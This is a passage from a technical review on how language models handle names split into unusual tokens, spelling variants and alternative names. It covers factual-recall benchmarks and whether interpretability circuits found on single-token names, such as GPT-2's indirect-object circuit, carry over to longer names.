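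|---|---|---|
| Another segmentation | "France" entered as six letters | Nothing in the text |
| Spelling variant | "Nicolas Sarközy" for "Nicolas Sarkozy" | The string, how often it occurs in training text, and often the segmentation |
| Different name | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for "Stevie Wonder" | All of these, and the model must also know that both names belong to one person |

Splitting the same name into different tokens is the cleanest test because the text, the fact and the entity's popularity all stay the same. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, prefer it to typos and paraphrases for this reason. It also gives many variants of each word. "France" has five gaps between letters, each of which can be cut or not, so it has 2⁵ = 32 segmentations if all the pieces are in the vocabulary.

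Artificially splitting a name makes its token sequence less familiar to the model, so results for such names may underestimate how well the model handles names that are always split.

### Accuracy under other segmentations

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Without training the models further, they split the input at random into smaller tokens, or into single characters. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its original performance with random segmentation and 90.8% with single characters. The other two models lost more, as the table shows. Its last three columns give accuracy on WikidataQA, a set of short factual questions.

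| Model | Average kept, random | Average kept, characters | WikidataQA, canonical | WikidataQA, random | WikidataQA, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% |

Models can therefore still recall facts when text is segmented in an unfamiliar way, but OLMo 2 lost well over a third of its correct answers on WikidataQA. The loss also depends on the questions, since Qwen lost only one percentage point with random segmentation on TriviaQA, another factual benchmark. These experiments split the whole question, not just the name, so some errors may come from misreading the other words.

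Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, do much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama instructions split into single characters, at most 32% of the words in the output were common English words. The output included misspellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although it was sometimes clearly related to the request.

Two further tests suggest that base models recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time when asked to repeat a split word and correct any typos, and the instruction-tuned version succeeded 92.0% of the time. When asked which of two words was misspelled, a real misspelling or a correctly spelled word split into unusual pieces, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A base model is trained to continue text in the same style, so it imitates the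 apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

The researchers supported this explanation by changing how they tuned a small Llama model. With the usual markers between instruction and response, 79% of the words it wrote in reply to single-character input were common English words, compared with 7% without any markers. A plain "Question" and "Answer" format also worked. But the share was only 18% when the researchers left out the instructions, cut each response in two and put the usual markers around the parts. The model apparently has to learn from instructions and responses as separate conversation turns, with a marked boundary between them.

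Much research on factual recall asks base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia to complete a sentence. If such a model gives a wrong answer when a name is split into tokens in an unusual way, it may have recognised the name and retrieved the fact, but then continued in the style of a misspelled text.

Training on varied segmentations can reduce the problem. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. When the model was trained only on canonical segmentation, its accuracy fell by 29.8% under random segmentation. Accuracy stayed almost constant when the training questions were also split at random, which suggests that, at least for this task, much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity with the segmentations.

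### Differences between languages

The results from English do not fully carry over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average performance loss relative to each model's results with canonical tokenization.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
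|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The same Llama model lost 12.3% with random segmentation in Zheng's English tests, about half as much, although the tasks were different. Languages that the tokenizer splits into more pieces per word were generally more sensitive. This average leaves out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, so there was little left to change.

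Within English, the model was also more likely to fail on a resegmented question when the question's words had more canonical tokens, even after Ghosh and Jyothi accounted for whether it had originally answered correctly. Names are often the most fragmented words in a question, so they may be especially vulnerable. But fragmented names also tend to be rare, and a model may have learned facts about rare entities less well. The analysis cannot separate the effect of fragmentation from that of rarity.

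Longer input explains only part of the loss. When Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark using only alternative segmentations whose length was within 5% of the canonical one, most of the loss remained, so moving the token boundaries is itself harmful. It is less clear why the languages differ, because languages with little training text also tend to have fewer tokens of their own, and the study did not vary these factors separately.

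### Recovering words from single letters

Yang and colleagues found evidence that a model answering questions written in single letters first rebuilds the usual words instead of working with the letters directly. The table gives their results on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last column shows the share of canonical tokens whose input embeddings closely matched vectors inside the model, at its best layer.

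| Model | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Recovery doesn't predict accuracy across model families. Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost the least accuracy, while Llama recovered more and lost 36 percentage points. Qwen may represent the words in a form that differs from its input embeddings, which this measure wouldn't detect. Timing may matter in Llama, which recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others much later.

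To test whether the model uses the recovered words, the researchers removed them. For a token $t$ such as "France", they took the vector $w_t$ that the model uses to predict that token, and changed the residual stream at each of its letters:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - \langle h_j, w_t\rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this removes the part of $h_j$ that points towards "France" and leaves the rest unchanged. They repeated the step in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers, but hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, removing the first quarter of recovered tokens caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the many tokens that appeared later seemed to have little effect on the answer.

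This is better evidence than recovery alone, but starting earlier also changes more layers. Qwen 2.5 7B also uses different vectors to read a token and to predict it, so the researchers looked for a word in one direction and removed a different one. Removing an unrelated word's direction from the same letters would show how much of the damage is specific to the right word.

Yang and colleagues entered "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter, and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When they blocked attention only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17, "Berlin" at 0.12 and "Madrid" at 0.07. The model still predicted capital cities, but it no longer clearly favored France's. This is a single example, and "France" is normally one token, so it shows how a model can rebuild a familiar token but not how it assembles a name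 that has no token of its own.

### How averages can hide changed answers

A model can keep most of its accuracy and still answer many questions differently. Random segmentation lowered Qwen's accuracy on WikidataQA from 81.2% to 73.6%, which means that between 7.6% and 45.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The lower limit assumes that Qwen gained no new correct answers. The upper limit assumes that it correctly answered all the questions it had previously got wrong, 18.8% of the total, and lost another 26.4% that it had previously got right.

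Jain and colleagues looked at individual problems instead. They gave the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B many segmentations of each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and always took the model's most likely answer. Non-canonical segmentations made most tasks harder and some easier. The model solved a few tasks only under a non-canonical segmentation, and repeatedly sampling answers to the canonical version did not solve them.

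They examined five of the tasks more closely, trying 256 random segmentations of each. The model solved one task under 13 segmentations, another under four, and the other three under one each. To test whether these rare successes were luck, the researchers started from the successful segmentations and merged neighbouring tokens one pair at a time, keeping each merge if the program still passed its tests. This produced 374 more successful segmentations for the first task, so that success was not just luck. For two of the tasks, however, it produced none, and no series of merges led back to the canonical segmentation.

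Programming tasks may exaggerate the effect, since one different token early in a program can change everything that follows. A short factual answer gives the model fewer chances to diverge. Still, a fact should be vulnerable whenever two answers have nearly equal scores, because a small change in the name's vector could reverse their order. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a fact is edited under the canonical segmentation, the edit does not always hold under another.

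### Spelling variants and alternative names

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset that tests factual recall under different names for the same entity. It uses Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by type, such as initialisms, birth names and misspellings. The researchers chose 33 of these labels, leaving out types where the redirect names something other than the article's subject, such as a book title that leads to its author.

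They combined the redirects with facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and removed alternative names that matched the label of another entity. The result covers 14,672 facts, each with the article's title and at least one other name, for a total of 15,888 alternatives. The question and the correct answer stay the same, and only the name changes. The following examples come from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia:

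| Question | Answer with the article's title | Answer with the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta: DJ (correct) | Jack Back: actor (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro: baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II: soccer (correct) |
| City of birth | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town (correct) | J M Coetzee: Cape Town (correct) |
| Occupation | Stan Coveleski: baseball player (correct) | Stan Covaleski: actor (wrong) |

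Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models, including Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o mini. They called a pair of answers consistent if both were right or both were wrong. Spelling variants, such as missing accents and punctuation, gave the most consistent results. Common errors, such as misspellings and wrong names, generally came next, and alternative names and abbreviations last. Initialisms like "NYT" were especially difficult, while longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain parts of the usual one. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

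An earlier trial with Pythia shows how often the outcome can change. It used 14,489 pairs of questions based on PopQA:

| | Article's title: correct | Article's title: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other name: correct | 4,285 | 608 |
| Other name: wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The outcome changed in 23.7% of the pairs, but nearly half of all pairs were consistent only because both answers were wrong. Pythia failed with the other name on about 40% of the questions it had answered correctly with the article's title. It answered correctly with the other name on about 8% of the questions it had gotten wrong with the title. The title that Wikipedia's editors prefer is therefore not always the best name for retrieving a fact.

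Some of these changes probably reflect guessing. "Pepillo II" sounds Spanish, and soccer is a reasonable guess for a Spanish athlete even if the model can't identify him. "Actor" looks like a default answer for an unfamiliar person. The model may also never have learned that Jack Back is David Guetta. It would then fail to recall the fact from the alias but could still recall it from his usual name.

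The researchers tried to measure such gaps by prompting Pythia to judge whether two names referred to the same entity. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to matching and non-matching pairs, was 52.2%, barely above chance. It confirmed true matches about as often for initialisms as for long names, even though recall was much less consistent for initialisms, so recognising the match explicitly doesn't explain the differences in recall. However, Pythia is a base model and often answered no, so it may have handled the yes-or-no format badly.

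A similar problem arises across languages, where the same entity can have entirely different names. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that models rarely answer consistently in two languages if they fail to match the entities' names between those languages.

### The effect of frequency

If a model learned facts separately for each of an entity's names, its accuracy with a name would depend on how often that name appeared in training. If all the names led to the same knowledge, the total number of mentions of the entity should matter too. Nishida and colleagues counted both in the training data of Pythia and other open models, using software that links names in text to Wikipedia articles. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly each count is related to accuracy after controlling for the other.

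| Model | Article's title: all mentions | Article's title: this name | Other names: all mentions | Other names: this name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For article titles, the frequency of the title added almost nothing to predictions of accuracy beyond how often the entity appeared under any name. For other names, both counts helped predict accuracy. This is evidence against entirely separate knowledge for each name. The correlations are weak, though, and a correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The analysis also covers only about 4,300 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because the software had to find both the entity and the exact name in the training data.

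*LMEnt* (2025) distinguishes training passages that name an entity explicitly, such as "Donald Trump", from those that use a phrase like "the 47th president" or a pronoun. Its results suggest that this difference also affects which facts a model learns, and may help explain why models forget some frequent ones. Counting all mentions together would hide this difference.

### Separating spelling from segmentation

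RedirectQA can't show whether a new name causes errors because it is less familiar or because the tokenizer splits it differently. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) uses a control that could help. It also tests the correct word split into as many tokens as the typo. For example, "young" is normally one token, but the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", so the control splits "young" into "y" and "oung". The number of tokens therefore can't explain any difference between the results for "youneg" and the split "young".

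Tsuji and colleagues had models identify a word from its definition and looked for neurons that responded more to typos than to either version of the correct word. All the models had many of these neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the late layers. Switching off the top 0.5% in the smallest Gemma 2 reduced accuracy with typos from 86% to 73%, but it also reduced accuracy on correct text from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons apparently help with language in general, so their positions don't show where a model corrects a misspelled name.

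The same control would work for RedirectQA. If a model fails on "Stan Covaleski", an experimenter could split "Stan Coveleski" into the same number of tokens and ask again. A correct answer would suggest that the misspelling caused the failure, while another wrong answer would suggest that the split was enough to cause it.

### Whether recall happens in the same place

If the model answers correctly when a name is split into different tokens, it can still retrieve the fact, but the answer doesn't show where it does so. The vector at the end of the name might become almost the same as usual within a few layers, after which recall proceeds normally. The model might also take longer to assemble the name and retrieve the fact later, or it might use more of the name's positions. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to assemble the name, retrieve the fact or carry it to the end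 of the prompt.

In OLMo 2 7B, Jain and colleagues measured how far a new segmentation moves the vector at the last token of a programming prompt. During pretraining, the average shift shrank in every layer they show except the last, where it grew. So the model learns to represent different segmentations more similarly, though not identically. But the last token of a prompt comes long after any name in it, so these measurements don't show whether the vectors at the name become similar.

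The best internal evidence on different names for the same entity is that "FBI" and its full form share a top neuron in Qwen 2.5, but such matches were much less common in other model families. Nishida and colleagues did not examine their models' internal activations and left the mechanism to future work.

Activation patching could locate the failures. If a model answers a question about France correctly when the name is one token, but not when it is split in two, the experimenter could copy the vector at the single token "France" into the position of the second piece, one layer at a time. If this restores the answer in early layers, the model had failed to assemble the name, but the later steps still work. If no layer restores it, the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in how later positions read from the name. Tracing the cases where both versions succeed would also improve on Choe and colleagues'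 comparison of single-token and multi-token subjects, because the entity, the fact and the wording would stay the same.

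## Why a circuit found on single-token names may not describe longer ones

When researchers search for a circuit, the set of components behind a task, they usually use prompts in which every name is a single token, so they don't see how the model joins the pieces of a longer name. In one of the best-known examples, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and write the one that remains.

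### The indirect-object circuit and its names

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that perform most of this task. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads produce the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John", where previous token heads have copied the name. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) use the signal to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other ten heads are backups for the name movers or work against them.

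The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56 for the full model. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts that contained three unrelated names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit alone produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

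Such an average only makes sense if a given position has the same role in every prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all one token long. They also averaged separately over each of their 15 sentence templates. Patching between two prompts also requires matching positions.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) still defines the task with single-token names. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows multi-token names in factual questions, but each replacement name must have as many tokens as the original.

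### What changes with a longer name

"Mary" is a single token, so the model doesn't need to assemble it. A head that carries "Space" to the position of "Needle" has no name pieces to move in prompts that use only such names, so no search on those prompts can find it. If someone then ran the circuit alone on longer names, an average would replace that head's output, and the name's last token would receive little information about the rest of the name. The circuit could fail even if its 26 heads could choose perfectly between two assembled names.

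Kamoda and colleagues found that in the first layer of GPT-2 small, heads 7 and 11 were the best at matching tokens that often occur together, such as the pieces of words and names. Neither head is in Wang's circuit, which gives some reason to think the circuit may not describe longer names. The circuit's first-layer heads, 1 and 10, detect duplicate tokens, which agrees with Kamoda's result for head 1.

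The circuit contains no MLPs, and Wang and colleagues left them all active. Knocking out any single MLP after the first barely hurt performance, but knocking out all of those together made the task impossible. MLPs evidently matter even for a single-token name like "Mary", and with longer names they probably also have to combine the tokens.

Longer names also shift everything that follows them. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can be one token, and "Emilee", which can be two, "Emi" and "lee". Putting "Emilee" in place of "Mary" has this effect:

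| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "Mary" | When | Mary | and | John | went | to |
| With "Emilee" | When | Emi | lee | and | John | went |

With longer names, an average at position 4 would mix a name with a conjunction. Counting from the start of each name doesn't solve the problem, because an induction head that reads from the position after the first "John" would read the next word of the sentence, but after "Emi" it would read another part of the name.

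Different multi-token names can also share a token, which different single-token names cannot. In "Tim Jordan and Michael Jordan went to the store", "Jordan" occurs twice, so a head that detects repeated tokens would respond even though neither man has been mentioned again. The model would have to compare the first names or the whole names, which the original prompts never required.

The S-inhibition heads raise a related question, because they tell the name movers both which token to avoid and where it is. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by reversing or randomising each of them, and found that the logit difference was approximately

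$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 for the correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or reversed token signal. Position therefore has more than twice the effect. The researchers expect this signal to depend mostly on the distance between the two mentions of the subject. When they patched in the heads' output from prompts with a longer beginning, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), but the extra words came before both mentions and left the distance between them the same. A longer name between the mentions would change it. The circuit already works with templates of different lengths, so one or two extra tokens may do no harm. If the subject itself has several tokens, though, it is unclear which of them the distance would refer to.

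Name movers largely copy whatever token they attend to, so a name mover that attended to "lee" would start the answer with "lee". To write "Emilee", the model has to attend to "Emi" or read the assembled name, as Feucht and colleagues' concept-copying heads seem to do. The output is also harder to measure, because a logit difference between single tokens compares only the first pieces of two names and is zero if both names begin with the same piece. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring complete answers token by token.

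If longer names behave like the split words that Busigin and Pinter studied, their assembly also ends later. An experiment on a fixed range of layers could then cover the whole process for a two-token name but stop too early for a four-token one. The athlete circuit in Pythia shows how this might happen. The AutoCircuit library's version of that circuit, *Sports players official*, uses three-token names because they provide more data. Google DeepMind's detailed account of how the tokens combine covered only two-token names, so the library's version is coarser. At the first two name tokens, it includes every connection between components in the first two layers, except those of the second MLP. But at the last name token, it still leaves out every attention head after those two layers. If three-token names take more layers to assemble, the circuit omits heads that are still bringing information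 to the last token. Two layers may be enough for most athletes, since DeepMind's reduced model stayed accurate without the later heads, but an average over all names could hide a loss of accuracy on the longest.

Finally, names that fit in one token are an unusual sample. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 were a single token in all 12, and the number in each tokenizer ranged from 4,998 to 20,020. Frequent and short names were much more likely to be a single token. Gender and ethnicity also mattered, even after the researchers controlled for frequency and length. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 64.8% of those associated with White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) reports a similar bias towards White male names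 in GPT-2's tokenizer.

Matching longer names by token count aligns their positions without making the names comparable, because a model may recognise some names before their last token. At the same position, the model could have identified the entity in one prompt but not yet in the other.

### Position-aware circuit discovery

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed a method that can handle prompts of different lengths. Like earlier automatic methods, it gives every connection, or edge, between two components a score. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ at the same position, the score is

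$$g(u,v) = (z^*_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z^*_u$ is its output on a changed prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the performance measure $M$, such as the logit difference, with respect to the input of $v$. The score estimates how much $M$ would change if only this edge carried the changed output. Haklay and colleagues added similar scores for edges between positions, which attention creates.

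Earlier automatic methods usually summed an edge's scores over all positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another then totals zero and drops out of the circuit. Summing also favours edges that matter slightly at every position over edges that matter a great deal at one. Haklay and colleagues measured both effects for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas applying the same method to different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. The bias toward edges that matter slightly everywhere had about as large an effect as cancellation.

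To compare prompts of different lengths, the researchers divide each one into labelled spans, using what they call a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another could both be the "subject" span. The score of an edge from span $s_1$ to span $s_2$ is the sum over all pairs of positions in the two spans, averaged over the prompts $x$ in the dataset $D$:

$$g_S(u_{s_1}, v_{s_2}) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{i \in s_1}\sum_{j \in s_2} g_x(u_i, v_j)$$

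In an invented example, an edge from the subject to the final token scores 0.5 for "war" in one prompt, and 0.1 for "Black" and 0.3 for "Plague" in another. Adding the scores within each prompt gives 0.5 and 0.4, and the edge's score is their average, 0.45. The algorithm then builds a circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the edge with the largest absolute score that connects to the circuit so far. To run the circuit on a particular prompt, it converts each selected edge back into all the corresponding edges between tokens.

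Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B. One task, which they tested only in GPT-2, was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. On this task, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the older kind and were about as faithful. On the other two, the indirect-object task and a test of gender bias, they also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people, provided that the language model was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

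These gains don't show that the method works for longer names, because the researchers used Wang's single-token names and, in the bias test, 32 single-token professions. Only other parts of the sentence, such as "to the store", varied in length. Segmentation did cause one problem with the year prompts, as Llama 3 got none of them right while GPT-2 got them all right. Llama's tokenizer splits a year into three digits and one digit, so the model had presumably never been trained on a year split after its first two digits.

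Grouping a whole name into one span would also hide how the model combines the name's tokens. Scores of opposite sign can still cancel within the span. In "Space Needle", a head that reads "Space" from the position of "Needle" gets the same label as a head that reads "Needle" from its own position, because both edges run from the name to the name. The circuit might therefore include this edge without showing whether it combines the two tokens. Converting the edge back to individual token positions would also switch on the head at every position in the name, including those where it does nothing useful.

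A finer schema could avoid some of this by putting the last token of a name in one span and any earlier tokens in another. The method allows empty spans, so a one-token name would leave the span for earlier tokens empty. Edges from the earlier tokens to the last would then appear as a separate group. Names of three or more tokens would still have several tokens in one span, so the schema would not show how information moves among them.

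### Whether circuits carry over to changed prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the indirect-object circuit applies beyond its original prompts. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occurred twice. In another version, they mentioned Mary three times. A method that discards every repeated name should fail on these prompts, but GPT-2 small still tended to prefer "Mary". The researchers ran the original circuit on the prompts and then searched for new circuits.

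| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness of original circuit | Edges in the circuit found on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | 110 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 120 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 130 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so the ideal value is 1. The new circuits reused all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original and added only edges from the extra mentions of Mary.

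Without the new edges, however, the original circuit described the model poorly. It did much better than the full model because the test had disconnected the extra mentions of Mary from the heads that detect duplicates. The circuit didn't include those connections because the original prompts mentioned Mary only once. "John" was therefore the only repeated name the circuit could detect, so it avoided the wrong answer almost automatically.

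Multi-token names could cause the same kind of error. The original prompts give no reason to include certain edges, so the circuit leaves them out, and the test then removes them on new prompts where the model needs them. In Nainani's case, removing the edges made the circuit look better than the model, but cutting off the first half of a name would more likely make it look worse.

Nainani and colleagues changed how often names appear in the prompt, but they followed Wang's procedure for generating prompts and treated each name as a single token. Their results make it plausible that a circuit for multi-token names would keep the original circuit's heads and add edges that combine each name's tokens, but they didn't test this.

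Other changes to the prompts give less encouraging results. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found separate circuits for variants of four tasks that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, and tested each circuit on related variants of its task. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. For the indirect-object task, both worked in 3 of 21 pairs, only one worked in 14, and neither worked in 4. This study did not vary name length either.

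In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt separately and found that in GPT-2 small the circuit depends strongly on which name comes first. Their method needs no second prompt to patch from, so it could help with names of unequal length. It identifies what causes a head to attend to a token, which might reveal the heads that collect the pieces of a name, but it doesn't explain how an MLP combines them.

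The circuit also varies between models. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE use different kinds of attention head for the same task. Removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but slightly raised OLMo's.

However, two circuits can differ even when the model is doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits separately on rare and common tokens, using a task in which Pythia had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. Yet each circuit also worked on tokens of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Longer names tend to be rarer, so a search on them might also return a larger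 circuit for reasons unrelated to assembling the name from its tokens. Extra edges are therefore evidence of a different mechanism only if they make a difference when the circuit runs on longer names.

### Testing faithfulness by token count

A direct test would measure the circuit's faithfulness separately for names of one, two, three and more tokens, because a single average can hide large differences between groups of prompts. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect-object prompts, and it completed 79.7% of them with the right name. It failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which the object was "the keys" but on only 7.5% of the others, although researchers normally treat these objects as interchangeable. The model may not have picked the wrong person in these cases, since "the keys to" often continues with a place and any word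 other than the correct name counted as a failure.

Researchers should test only names that the full model handles correctly and report how many they excluded at each length. Otherwise, a poor result could come from the model instead of the circuit. They should also run exactly the edges in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, as many studies do, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With longer names, those extra connections could include assembly edges that the circuit lacks, making it look more complete than it is.

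Frequency is the main confounder when comparing one-token names with longer ones. Nayeem and Rafiei offer a useful design for controlling it. They used 200 pairs, each combining a one-token name with a name of two or three tokens, and matched the names in each pair for frequency, length in letters, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They chose their settings on half of the pairs and took the final measurements on the other half. But they could not observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. A circuit study could do so with Pythia or OLMo, whose training data is public.

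Comparing different splits of the same name removes the remaining differences between names. If a tokenizer normally keeps "Mary" whole, an experimenter could enter it as "M" and "ary" and run the same circuit. An artificial split is unusual input, so a failure on the split names alone might only reflect that. If faithfulness fell about equally for the split names and for matched names that naturally have two tokens, the number of tokens would be the most likely cause. A fall only for the natural two-token names would suggest that something else about those names is the cause.

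If faithfulness falls, researchers can search for a new circuit on the longer names and add its early edges to the old one. If faithfulness then recovers, the old circuit was mostly right but incomplete. But a high score from one search over names of all lengths would not prove that they share a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box. A circuit for either task alone failed on the other, but the mixed data produced one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Most of its edges came from the two separate circuits.

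The following invented example shows how much the choice of names could matter. Suppose that a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.92 on one-token names and 0.61 on longer ones, and that 80% of the names in the test set are one token long. If the full model performs equally well on both groups, the average is

$$0.80 \times 0.92 + 0.20 \times 0.61 \approx 0.86$$

In the news text that Morand and colleagues examined, 87% of the names had more than one token under Pythia's tokenizer. With that share, the average would be

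$$0.13 \times 0.92 + 0.87 \times 0.61 \approx 0.65$$

The circuit and the model are the same in both calculations. A faithfulness above 1 can distort an average in the other direction. If half the prompts scored 0.6 and half 1.4, the average would be a perfect 1.0, even though the circuit described neither half well.

This matters for safety arguments that rely on circuits. Suppose a developer finds the components a model uses to decide whether to reveal someone's private information, and argues that the model will protect everybody because these components work as intended. If the developer tested the circuit mostly on one-token names, the argument depends on the assumption that the model decides the same way for longer names. In the invented example, the reported faithfulness of 0.86 would seem to support that assumption, but the 0.61 for longer names would count against it. People with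 longer names would also differ demographically from people with one-token names, since names associated with Black women are much less likely to be a single token than names associated with White men.

A low score on longer names would mean that the circuit cannot support a prediction about them, not that the model reveals their information. High performance by the circuit alone would not show that the model is safe, either. When Mary appeared three times, the original indirect-object circuit favoured the right answer by 3.174, but the full model favoured it by only 1.227. A developer who relied on that circuit would have been too confident about prompts that were harder for the model. Until someone has tested the circuit on longer names, a developer can use it as evidence only about one-token names and has to test the model's behaviour on longer ones directly.
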